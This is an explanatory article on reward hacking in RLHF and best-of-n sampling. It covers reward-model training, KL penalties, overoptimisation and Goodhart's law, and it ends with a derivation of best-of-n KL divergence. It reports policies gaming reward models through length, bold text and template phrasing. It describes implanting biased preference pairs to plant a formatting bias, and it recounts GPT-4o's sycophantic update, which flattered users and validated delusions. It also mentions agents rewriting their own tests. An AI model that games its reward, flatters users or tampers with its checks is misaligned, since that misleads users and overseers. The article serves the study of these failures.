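# Reward hacking on learned reward models under best-of-n sampling and preference losses

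## What is a learned reward model, and when is it being exploited?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number scoring how good the response is. Developers train it on human judgements, then use it in place of human judges, who are too slow and expensive to rate every response a language model produces during tuning. The score may estimate, for example, which response a user would prefer or which one best fits a set of safety goals (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to make InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, relies on such a score.

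The reward model's score is an estimate, so it has errors. Tuning searches for responses with high scores, so it finds both good responses and responses whose scores are too high. Researchers call exploiting those errors reward hacking.

### From comparisons to scores

Annotators usually pick the better of two responses to the same prompt rather than scoring each one. This is much easier than writing an ideal answer. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early OpenAI study, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected about 65,000 such choices from hired labellers, who compared pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. People disagreed a good deal even on this narrow task. Labellers made the same choice as the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

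To turn choices into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of an annotator preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%.

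The network itself is normally a pretrained language model with its last layer swapped out: where the original layer predicted the next word, the new one returns a single number. Training then adjusts the weights to make this loss as small as possible on average over all the comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Suppose the network currently scores A one point above B. If the annotator chose A, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap a little. If the annotator chose B, the loss is 1.31 and training narrows the gap by a larger amount. When 73% of annotators choose A and 27% choose B, these effects balance at a gap of 1.

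The gap between two responses' scores measures how reliably people choose one over the other, which can differ from how much better it is. A small flaw that everybody notices can lower a response's score more than a serious one that half the annotators miss. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, that comparisons determine only the differences between scores, because adding 10 to every score leaves every predicted preference unchanged. A single score is therefore meaningful only relative to a chosen baseline. Stiennon's team set one by shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero. Liu and colleagues also stress that the formula treats all annotators as if they shared one set of preferences. When they don't, the fitted score blends their preferences and may not match any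 one annotator's.

A comparison also leaves out the reason for the choice. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback, in which several models were asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer, which was more up to date, longer and more cautious, but the label does not show which of these qualities mattered. If correct answers are also longer and more cautious in most of the training pairs, the reward model will learn to reward length and caution too. Stiennon and colleagues measured one such bias. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while their larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of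 the time.

Reward models can still be useful. On news articles, which were absent from its training comparisons, the same reward model agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as labellers agreed with one another (66.9%). But these figures are for ordinary summaries, not ones selected for their scores.

### Optimising against the scores

In reinforcement learning terms, a language model is a "policy", a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response. The model before optimisation is the "reference policy".

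The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The developer draws n responses from the reference policy, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. This changes which responses reach the user without changing the language model's weights. Increasing n optimizes more strongly for high scores.

Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. An algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), samples responses, scores them with the reward model and makes the high-scoring ones more probable, over many small steps. Unchecked, this can move the model far from the kind of text that annotators compared. Developers therefore subtract from the reward a penalty for distance from the reference policy, usually measured by the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence. The KL divergence is the average log ratio of a response's probability under the optimised policy to its probability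 under the reference policy, taken over responses sampled from the optimised policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Two responses are enough to see how it behaves. Suppose a prompt allows only A and B, and the reference policy produces each half the time. After optimisation the policy produces A 90% of the time. The KL divergence is then

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats

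A policy that always produced A would be ln 2, or 0.69 nats, from the reference policy, the maximum possible distance in this example. That distance depends heavily on how rare A is under the reference policy. If the reference policy produced A once in a thousand tries, the distance would be 6.9 nats.

With the penalty in place, the objective of reinforcement learning is to find the policy π that maximises

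E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is a response drawn from π, π_ref is the reference policy, E is the average over prompts and responses, and β is a positive number that sets the penalty per nat. Stiennon and colleagues included the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single type of response and to keep its outputs close to those in the reward model's training data, where the scores are somewhat reliable.

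Liu and colleagues show that the optimal policy for this objective multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. This is the tilted policy, and no other policy gets a higher average score for the same KL divergence. In the example, suppose A scores one point above B. The tilted policy then produces A 73% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.25. Lowering β penalises KL divergence less, which turns a modest difference in score into near certainty, whether or not the difference reflects anything real. If A earned its extra point by being padded, the policy moves just as far, towards padding. KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved, but not whether the move was an improvement.

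A third family of methods, preference losses, trains the policy directly on the preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO).

### When a higher score stops meaning a better response

Researchers need two measurements to tell whether optimisation has helped. The proxy reward is the learned score being optimised, and the gold reward is whatever the study treats as the truth. Ideally the gold reward is human judgement, but that is expensive to collect at every step of an experiment. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They could then optimise against a small model and check the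 result against the large one as often as they liked.

This arrangement is convenient, but Gao and colleagues acknowledged that it leaves out the error that arises when labellers' choices differ from what people actually want. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) used a similar set-up in *Correlated Proxies* and found that enough optimisation could exploit their gold reward model too, so they did not train a policy directly on it.

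A reward exploit is a feature of responses that raises proxy reward without raising gold reward, such as length beyond the point where it helps. Overoptimisation is optimisation past the point where gold reward peaks, while proxy reward is still rising. An exploit can occur without overoptimisation. For example, a model may pad its answers while gold reward still rises, because other improvements in the answers outweigh the harm from padding.

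A rise in proxy reward can have three different outcomes, which people often confuse. In one, the responses really are better. Human evaluators preferred summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter model, which was tuned against a reward model, to human-written ones 61% of the time. They preferred summaries from a model ten times the size without that tuning 43% of the time. Some of the improvement across the study's models came from longer summaries, but most of it remained after correcting for length.

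In another outcome, gold reward rises, but by less than proxy reward. This is close to unavoidable. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus random noise that is independent of quality. Choosing responses with high proxy reward then selects partly for quality and partly for noise. Gao and colleagues showed that when the gold reward and the noise are both normally distributed, each extra point of proxy reward brings, on average, a gain in gold reward equal to the variance of the gold reward divided by the sum of the two variances. If the variances are equal, gold reward rises by half a point on average. A developer who trusts the proxy will overstate the progress, but further optimization still raises gold reward.

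The gain can also be nothing at all. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, reports a production system in which a change of prompt raised one pass rate, awarded by an automated judge, from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had picked up the judge's favourite vocabulary. The system's precision at finding defects, which was the actual job, stayed where it was. (The judge here was a language model and the optimisation acted on a prompt, so the case is a cousin of reward-model exploitation rather than an instance of it.)

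A fall in the gold reward is a serious concern. In the RLHF experiment of Laidlaw and colleagues, reinforcement learning without any penalty lowered the gold reward from 16.37 for the reference policy to a median of 9.16 over five runs. Stiennon and colleagues had earlier found the same effect with human judges, when they optimised several policies against an early version of their reward model using penalties of different strengths. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with human preferences. When the gold reward falls, it is sensible to stop optimising or return to an earlier policy, whereas a gain that is merely exaggerated can be discounted.

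Reward scores have no natural zero, so a proxy reward can be higher than the gold reward without exaggerating the gain. As Wahi notes, a proxy that equals the gold reward plus a constant ranks every response correctly, and optimising it does no harm. The difference between the two rewards is meaningful only once they are on a common scale, but a fall in gold reward can be interpreted without rescaling.

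Overoptimisation also differs from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. Lambert explains in *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF that an overoptimised policy earns high proxy reward on new prompts too. Testing it on held-out prompts with the same reward model therefore will not expose the problem, so the gold measurement has to come from another source.

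The term "reward hacking" is looser, and authors define it differently. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a higher proxy reward can never go with a lower true one. They found that, over the full range of possible policies, this holds only in trivial cases, such as a constant reward. By that standard practically every reward model is hackable, so the standard is little help in judging a particular training run. Laidlaw and colleagues set a more practical test, in which the proxy must correlate with the true reward on the reference policy's own outputs, and hacking occurs when the optimised policy ends up with less true reward than the reference policy. A policy whose gold reward climbs from 0 to 1.2 and then falls to 0.5 is overoptimised, because it has passed its peak, but it has not hacked the reward under this test, because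 0.5 is still better than 0. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses a much broader definition that counts any case in which the proxy far exceeds the true reward. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, also include agents that rewrite their own tests or tamper with their computer environment, which is a different problem because no learned score is involved.

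### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law describes the general problem. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The law is often stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds. In the regressional kind, selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its noise, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone, an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019). In the extremal kind, selection reaches a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. For example, longer answers were better among the responses that annotators compared, but answers ten times as long are not. In the causal kind, the measure and goal merely share a cause, so raising one does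 nothing for the other. If informative answers tend to be long, adding words still does not add information. In the adversarial kind, another agent with its own goals games the measure.

In the simple normal case, regressional error alone makes the measure overstate the gain in the goal but never makes the goal fall. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) labels the same distinction "weak" and "strong", where strong means that a higher measure goes with a lower goal among the top-scoring cases. Gao and colleagues did observe falls, which they attributed mainly to extremal error. They expected no adversarial effects because they judged the models of 2022 too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, but they warned that their measured trends might not hold once models could.

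## What does a concrete reward exploit look like?

The clearest examples come from Stiennon and colleagues, who published summaries from a policy they had deliberately optimised much too far. One summarised a Reddit post by a tenant whose landlord had left a broken fridge unrepaired for a month. It begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" The rest consists of misspelt fragments complaining about the effect on the lease, swearing directed at the landlord and a final plea for help.

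The other samples are nearly interchangeable with this one. Somebody is being stubborn, a reasonable compromise has failed, there are two kinds of damage (such as financial and relational, or social and academic), and the summary ends with swearing and a plea. In the human-written summary of another post, the 28-year-old author wants to learn gymnastics. In the policy's summary, he is stubbornly postponing his hobby and wants to change a "policy". Stiennon's team judged the samples long and poor but noted that the rough gist of each post still comes through, so the reward model was probably still responding to content. The highest scores went to summaries that kept the gist and followed this template.

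The policy that wrote them was 250 nats from the reference policy, while the study's main policies were 14 and 18 nats from it. Training gives a policy many chances to find phrasing that a reward model overrates. OpenAI's blog post about the same project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, describes a run of a million episodes, in each of which the policy writes one summary and receives one score.

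These samples came from a policy in the experiment where human preference first rose and then fell as the KL penalty weakened. That experiment covered one reward model on one narrow task, but it used human judges, whereas Gao and colleagues used a second reward model.

Stiennon's team also ran best-of-n sampling with n up to 2,048, selecting summaries with their reward models and, separately, with ROUGE, a formula that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. Human preference peaked sooner and at a lower level under ROUGE, so fixed formulas can be exploited too, in this case more severely than the learned reward models.

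Where might the closing plea have come from? One of the team's other tests offers a clue. They took human-written summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the original above the altered version only 34.3% of the time, so the pointless question usually helped. Many posts elsewhere in the dataset do ask for advice, which would explain why a closing question went with good summaries in training. (The team had optimised the strange policy against an early reward model of the same size, and probably ran this test on a later one, so the match is suggestive and no more.)

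The larger reward model, with 6.7 billion parameters, scored the original above the version with the added question 74.5% of the time. It did worse than the smaller model at comparing a post's title with the same title repeated twice, scoring the single title higher only 58.4% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the smaller model. The two models have different weaknesses, and the larger one isn't more robust to every exploit.

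### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a reward model has learned to judge quality perfectly, except that it also adds 0.01 points for every word. The gold reward is quality alone. Five responses to one prompt come out as follows:

| Response | Quality | Words | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 80 | 5.8 |
| B | 7 | 120 | 8.2 |
| C | 6 | 260 | 8.6 |
| D | 4 | 420 | 8.2 |
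| E | 3 | 600 | 9.0 |

If the developer draws only A and B, best-of-n sampling correctly picks B, which has a proxy reward of 8.2 and a quality of 7. With A to D in the pool, it picks C, which has a higher proxy reward (8.6) but a lower quality (6). With all five, it picks E, which has the highest proxy reward (9.0) and the lowest quality (3).

The reference policy produced E by chance, as it would have without a reward model. Only the number of draws changed. If one response in a hundred is a rambling one like E, the chance of drawing at least one is 4% with four draws, 63% with a hundred, and 92% with 256. Best-of-n sampling produces surface exploits like this without any learning. Wang and colleagues describe such exploits as the start of a strategy, in which a policy learns that polishing what the evaluator can see earns more reward than doing the task. That may be a fair description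 of some reinforcement learning runs.

A larger pool doesn't always make the selected response worse. A sixth response with a quality of 9 in 100 words would correctly win with a score of 10.0. E wins because the five responses differ by up to 520 words, worth 5.2 points of proxy reward, while their quality differs by only 4 points. A small error per word becomes a serious problem when responses vary a lot in length but little in quality.

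The same five responses can also produce a bad training pair for a preference loss. A common recipe is to sample five responses, score them with a reward model, and train on the highest scorer as the preferred response and the lowest as the rejected one. Here, E is preferred and A is rejected, though A is two points better. Training on this pair makes the policy more likely to write responses like E, the worst of the five.

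### Length

Length is the most familiar exploit in real examples too. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model undervalued edits that improved a summary by shortening it. The problem seems specific to shortening, because when an edit made the summary longer, human judges preferred the edited version 88.6% of the time and the larger reward model scored it higher 89.2% of the time.

The policies tuned against these reward models wrote summaries that were longer than the human-written ones. To estimate how much of their success was due to length, the team fitted a logistic regression to labellers' choices. Its predictors were which policies had written the two summaries and the log ratio of the summaries' lengths. Setting the log ratio to zero estimates the preference between summaries of equal length. With this adjustment, the rate at which labellers preferred the tuned models' summaries to human-written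 ones fell by about 5 percentage points, to about 65% for the larger model. Length accounted for about a third of the larger model's advantage over the same-sized model without the tuning.

A third is a lot for a task with so little room for padding, since Stiennon's team wanted summaries shorter than 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Chatbot answers have no such limit, and there the problem grew large enough to distort public rankings. Lambert recalls that in April 2024 a 7-billion-parameter model appeared to beat GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a benchmark judged by GPT-4 itself, but the result did not hold up in real use. The maintainers of AlpacaEval and of WildBench, a similar benchmark, later added corrections for length. Some developers have added a length term to DPO's loss for the same reason.

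People also tend to choose longer answers, though less strongly than GPT-4 does. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) counted words in about 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two chatbots. The winning answers averaged 192 words and the losing ones 160. In AlpacaEval's comparisons, the answers GPT-4 chose averaged 325 words and the ones it rejected 239.

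These averages don't prove that anyone was rewarding length for its own sake, since longer answers often contain more information. Lambert makes this point in defence of Starling Beta, which climbed ten places on Chatbot Arena after training with PPO. He thinks its longer answers helped readers. A statistical correction for length also can't separate useful words from padding. It removes the estimated effect of both, so it may unfairly penalize a model whose answers are longer because they are more complete.

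### Formatting

Zhang and colleagues went beyond counting and deliberately implanted a bias, so theirs is the best-controlled demonstration of how a flaw in the comparisons ends up in a policy's responses. They started from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of GPT-4 ratings for several responses to each prompt, and kept 71,600 pairs with a clear difference in rating. To train a baseline reward model, they removed the examples that contained bold text or lists. They then added back a small number of pairs in which the two responses differed only in formatting, and always marked the formatted one as preferred.

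Adding a small share of biased pairs increased the reward model's preference for bold text and lists. On test pairs that differed only in bold text, the baseline reward model scored the bold version higher 57.5% of the time. Adding biased pairs equal to 0.35% of the data raised this to 66%, and 0.70% raised it to 88%. For lists, 0.14% raised the rate from 51% to 71.5%. If the percentages refer to the full dataset, 0.70% is about 500 pairs.

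One likely reason is that the responses in an ordinary pair differ in dozens of ways, so a reward model learns only a little about any single feature from each pair. When the responses differ only in bold text, everything the model learns from the pair is about bold text. Zhang's team had also removed the examples from which the model might have learned the opposite. In an uncleaned dataset, where bold text sometimes appears in the worse response, it might take more than 500 bad pairs to have the same effect.

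The team then optimised against the biased scores. For best-of-n sampling, they used a Llama 3 chat model with 8 billion parameters and a reward model trained with 0.70% bold pairs and 1.40% list pairs. As n increased from 1 to 256, the share of selected responses with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

Not all of this increase is due to the implanted bias. Lists also became more common when the team selected with the baseline reward model, which had shown almost no direct preference for them (51%). Zhang and colleagues count this as bias too, but it could equally be that the better answers to many prompts happen to contain lists. The comparison between reward models is more informative than the rise itself. Selecting with reward models that had implanted biases generally led to more formatting than selecting with the baseline.

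Training produced much bigger changes than sampling. The team started with a version of Llama 3 that hardly used bold text and trained it against the reward model with both biases in three ways: offline DPO, iterative DPO and PPO. In offline DPO, the starting model wrote all the responses, which the reward model then ranked for training. Iterative DPO split the prompts into three batches, and the latest version of the model wrote new responses for each batch.

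| Zhang and colleagues' models | Bold text (% of responses) | Lists (% of responses) | AlpacaEval win rate, length-controlled (%) | School maths, GSM8K (%) | Coding, HumanEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4 | 27.0 | 10.2 | 76.9 | 63.4 |
| Offline DPO | 4.2 | 44.8 | 21.4 | 79.4 | 63.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9 | 55.6 | 33.1 | 80.5 | 62.8 |
| PPO | 22.7 | 46.9 | 28.8 | 73.6 | 64.0 |

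The model trained with iterative DPO used bold text more than six times as often as the one trained with offline DPO, although both had the same budget of reward-model queries. After its first 20,000 prompts, the iterative model used about as much formatting as the offline model did after all 60,000. Offline DPO trains only on responses that the starting model wrote, and few of those had any bold text. In the second round of iterative DPO, the model already uses more bold text, so the reward model has more bold responses to rank highest, and the third round starts from a higher level again.

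This is at most a reward exploit without overoptimisation, because the table gives no good reason to think the answers got worse. The win rate on AlpacaEval tripled under iterative DPO, while scores on maths and coding, where formatting can't make a wrong answer right, moved by less than four points in either direction. Some of the higher win rate is probably real improvement, since most of the reward model's training data had nothing to do with formatting. Some may come from bias in the judge, because GPT-4 also favours bold text and the benchmark corrects only for length.

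### Flattery

Flattery can do more harm than extra bold text, and it has already reached a very large audience. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and it began withdrawing the update by the 28th. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that, beyond complimenting people, the updated model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Lambert reproduces a reply to a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet. The model called this incredibly powerful and treated the claim to be God as a serious step.

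OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weight of each signal affects the result. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people also tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

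Exploits usually work this way when a reward has several parts. A policy can raise the total by improving any part, and agreeing with the user is easier than being right more often. Lambert suspects that reinforcement learning will always favor whichever objective is easiest to improve, though he presents this as intuition. He also cites 2024 work by Sharma and colleagues for the view that training reinforces agreement when the preference data give too much weight to supportive, confident answers and too little to accurate ones.

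The case is better evidence of the harm than of the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that each change "may have played a part". The update combined the new signal with changes to memory and fresher data, and the company reported no experiment that removed one change at a time. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, which fits the later account but adds no measurement. OpenAI also reported there that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, which gives a sense of the scale.

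### How to show that a feature is an exploit

Optimised responses are usually longer, tidier and friendlier than unoptimised ones, and some of these changes are improvements. To show that a particular feature is an exploit, a researcher has to change only that feature, score both versions with the reward model, and ask a judge who was not involved in the training which version is better. If the score rises, the feature is an exploit if the judge sees no improvement, but if the judge also prefers the new version, the reward model has learned something true about quality.

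Zhang and colleagues carried out the first half of this test on seven systems that developers use to compare responses. They collected responses that contained a feature such as bold text, lists or emojis, and removed that feature from a copy of each. Each system then compared 200 of these pairs per feature. A system with no preference should favour the formatted version half the time, counting ties as half a win.

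Few of the models were neutral about formatting. FsfairX, an open Bradley-Terry reward model, scored the bold version higher in 95.5% of pairs and the version with lists in 68.5%, but the version with emojis in only 15%. A policy tuned against it would gain reward for bold text and lose reward for emojis. Skywork-Critic, a language model trained to act as a judge, favoured both bold text (99.25%) and emojis (97.25%). ArmoRM, which was trained to score several qualities separately, was neutral on lists (50.5%) but favoured bold text 98% of the time. Correcting some biases can also make others worse. When other researchers retrained FsfairX on data meant to correct several known biases, its preference for bold text fell to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose to 84%.

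These systems date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better. In a 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues still describe exploiting surface features such as wordiness, flattery, politeness and formatting as the most common form of reward hacking, but this is their judgement, not a new measurement of current reward models.

A win rate near 100% may also be less alarming than it sounds, because it measures how consistently a feature raises the score, not by how much. Reward models give such precise scores that they almost never record a tie, so a bonus of 0.001 points for bold text would produce a 100% win rate, just as a bonus of 5 points would. GPT-4, which can declare a tie, did so in 19% of the bold pairs. Whether optimisation will exploit a feature depends on the size of the bonus relative to the usual spread of scores among responses to the same prompt. In the invented example, length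 mattered because its bonus ranged over 5.2 points, while quality ranged over 4.

Zhang and colleagues' comparison lacks the other half of the test, the independent judge. They assumed that two responses with the same words are equally good. That's reasonable for emojis in a maths answer, but bold type on the key terms of a long explanation may well help a reader find them. Their figures therefore show that reward models respond to formatting, but not whether the models respond more than they should, which depends on how much the formatting helps readers.

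Using a language model as the judge doesn't settle this, because it may share the reward model's bias. In the same test, GPT-4 favoured bold text 89.5% of the time. In one example from Zhang's team, two answers correctly calculate the length of a building's shadow as 148.51 metres. GPT-4 preferred the second answer, apparently for its more formal working, but ranked the first higher when the researchers put parts of it in bold and changed nothing else. A judge with this bias would approve the exploit it was supposed to detect. The risk is greatest when the reward model learned from the same judge's ratings, as models trained on UltraFeedback did. Human readers are a better check, as are tasks whose answers a program can verify.

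Length is harder to test than bold type because adding words also changes an answer's content. New information changes the quality, and repetition probably makes the answer worse. A sensible approach is to try more than one kind of padding and have the judge assess how each affects quality. Stiennon's team avoided the problem by starting from edits that people had made as improvements and testing whether the reward model still scored the edited version higher when it was shorter.

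### When the human raters are wrong too

All of this assumes that the human judge can be trusted. If an exploit fools people as well as the reward model, proxy reward and human approval will rise together, and a study that uses human approval as its gold reward will report success. Collecting more ratings from the same people under the same conditions would not reveal the problem.

OpenAI ran into a version of this before the Stiennon study, in a project that Ziegler and colleagues published in 2019. Labellers gave high marks to summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor. The model had learned to copy sentences from the source text, the labellers liked copied sentences, and their choices agreed poorly with the researchers'. The reward model may have predicted the labellers' choices well, but those weren't the choices the researchers had wanted. For the later study, Stiennon's team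 gave its labellers detailed training, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their choices against the researchers' own.

Before its launch, the GPT-4o update also passed a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its automated evaluations looked good too, though none of them measured flattery specifically. A few expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' reactions were positive. The trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured users' immediate reactions, which were also part of the reward. An answer that pleased people for the wrong reasons would do well on both. OpenAI has since said that it will give more weight to long-term satisfaction and let testers' doubts block a release even when the metrics look good.

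Public votes can go wrong in the same way. When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it claimed second place on Chatbot Arena, but an experimental version had earned the votes. Lambert describes that version's answers as long, full of emojis and relentlessly enthusiastic. The version Meta released ranked far lower when the site tested it later. Voters may have rewarded style over substance, but the two versions may also have differed in other ways, and nobody had voters compare the same answers with and without the emojis.

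It is also unclear who should decide that raters are mistaken. The people who enjoyed GPT-4o's praise reported their reactions accurately. OpenAI could call the result a failure because its published guidelines for model behaviour discourage flattery and it judged that reassurance in the moment could harm people later. Stiennon's team openly made a similar choice by defining a good summary as one the researchers judged to be good. A claim that raters were misled is strongest when they change their minds after checking the facts, or when the answers they approved turn out to be false. Without such evidence, the raters may just have wanted something different from the researchers.

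Raters sometimes have good reasons for a preference that looks like bias. When Stiennon's labellers rated summaries of news articles, they scored the first three sentences of the article higher than the human-written summary. The three sentences were about 50% longer, so this looked like a bias towards length. The researchers checked 143 of the ratings and found 20 in which the copied sentences had won by at least three points on a seven-point scale. In 13 of those, the human-written summary had left out a key point. In 10, it contained information that was not in the article, because the news site had written it as a list of highlights for people who could already see the headline. Even after a correction for length, the copied sentences scored slightly higher, at 5.68 against 5.54.

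## How far does best-of-n sampling move a model, measured in KL divergence?

Because best-of-n sampling changes how often each response reaches the user, the selected responses follow a new policy, with its own KL divergence from the reference policy. Researchers want that number because it lets them plot four draws, a thousand draws and a reinforcement learning run on one axis. Most have calculated it from n alone:

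KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Here and below, log is the natural logarithm.

### Deriving the formula

Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, so we can replace each score with a rank. A response's rank, u, is the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that have a lower proxy reward. For example, a response with u = 0.9 outscores 90% of what the reference policy would write. We assume for now that no two responses tie and that each response is very rare. A single draw from the reference policy is then equally likely to land at any rank, so u has a density of 1 between 0 and 1.

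The best of n draws has a rank below u only when all n draws do. The draws are independent, so this happens with probability u^n. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's rank:

n × u^(n−1)

With n = 4, a response at the very top is four times as likely to reach the user as before, and one at the median is half as likely. Because the reference density is 1, the expression is also the ratio of new to old probability. The KL divergence is the average of its logarithm over the selected responses:

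KL = E[log(n × u^(n−1))] = log n + (n − 1) × E[log u]

Integration by parts gives the remaining average:

E[log u] = ∫₀¹ n × u^(n−1) × log u du = −1/n

Substituting −1/n produces the formula. The same density gives the winner's average rank, n/(n + 1), which is also its win rate against a fresh draw from the reference policy when the two are compared by proxy reward.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate by proxy reward |
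|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998% |

KL divergence grows slowly with n. Once n is large, each extra nat requires about 2.7 times as many draws. Best-of-n sampling would need about 180 million draws per prompt to match the 18 nats of one of Stiennon and colleagues' main policies, and about 10^109 to match the 250 nats of the policy that produced the garbled fridge summary.

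The formula doesn't include the reward model, so a perfect reward model, a random one and one that only counts emojis all give 5.91 nats at n = 1,000. The KL divergence measures how selective the sampling is, regardless of what it selects for.

### When the formula overstates the distance

For years, papers treated the formula log n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse one only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2^n. At n = 4, the true KL divergence is 0.46 nats and the formula gives 0.64. At n = 64, the policy almost always returns the better response, so the true divergence is almost at its maximum of log 2, or 0.69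 nats. The formula gives 3.17 nats and grows without limit as n increases.

The derivation goes wrong here because it treats every rank as a separate response. If one response covers the whole top half of the ranks, choosing more strictly within that half changes nothing. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the bound by showing that the formula is exact for a continuous range of ranks and that converting ranks into responses cannot increase the divergence. The formula stays exact if there are infinitely many responses, each with its own score, and the scores have a continuous, strictly increasing cumulative distribution.

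For long answers the error is usually negligible. Beirami and colleagues show that if no response has a probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With 64 draws and a δ of one in a million, this bound is 0.008 nats. The error can be large for short factual answers. When the researchers gave Google's Gemma 9B the prompt "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already far off at about 20 draws.

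They propose a better estimate, which uses ε, the probability that the reference policy assigns to the selected response:

d = (1 − ε)^n × [log n + (n − 1) × log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + [1 − (1 − ε)^n] × log([1 − (1 − ε)^n]/ε)

The factor (1 − ε)^n is the chance that n draws all miss that response. When the response is so rare that nε is tiny, the estimate reduces to the old formula. When nε is large, the estimate approaches log(1/ε), the KL divergence of a policy that always gives that response. In the two-response example, the estimate is 0.50 nats at n = 4, much closer to the true 0.46 than the old formula's value, and 0.69 nats at n = 64.

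A developer can compute ε from the language model's token probabilities and average d over many prompts. The estimate never exceeds the value given by the old formula. Beirami's team conjecture that its average also never falls below the true value. Tens of thousands of random numerical tests were consistent with this, but the team has not proved it. The estimate can also be noisy, because if the best response turns up only once in 10,000 draws, the result depends heavily on whether that response was sampled.

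Plots that use the old formula therefore place best-of-n sampling too far to the right, which makes it look less efficient than it is. Gao and colleagues used the formula in their experiments, including one with 60,000 draws, where they put the divergence at about 10 nats. That figure is an upper bound. Their prompts covered a broad range of instructions, and if some of these had short answers, the true average was lower.

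### One pool of samples for every n

The vertical axis of such a plot shows the estimated average reward at each n. The obvious way to estimate it is to draw n responses, keep the highest-scoring one, and repeat. Doing this once for every n from 1 to 64 takes 2,080 responses per prompt and yields a single noisy value at each n.

OpenAI's *WebGPT* (2021), about a model that answers questions by searching the web, describes a much cheaper method. It draws one pool of N responses and averages the result of best-of-n over every possible subset of size n. Nobody has to list the subsets. Sort the pool by proxy reward, from S₁ (lowest) to S_N (highest). The response S_i wins a subset when the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 responses below it, so the average is

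Σ (from i = n to N) [C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)] × gold reward of S_i

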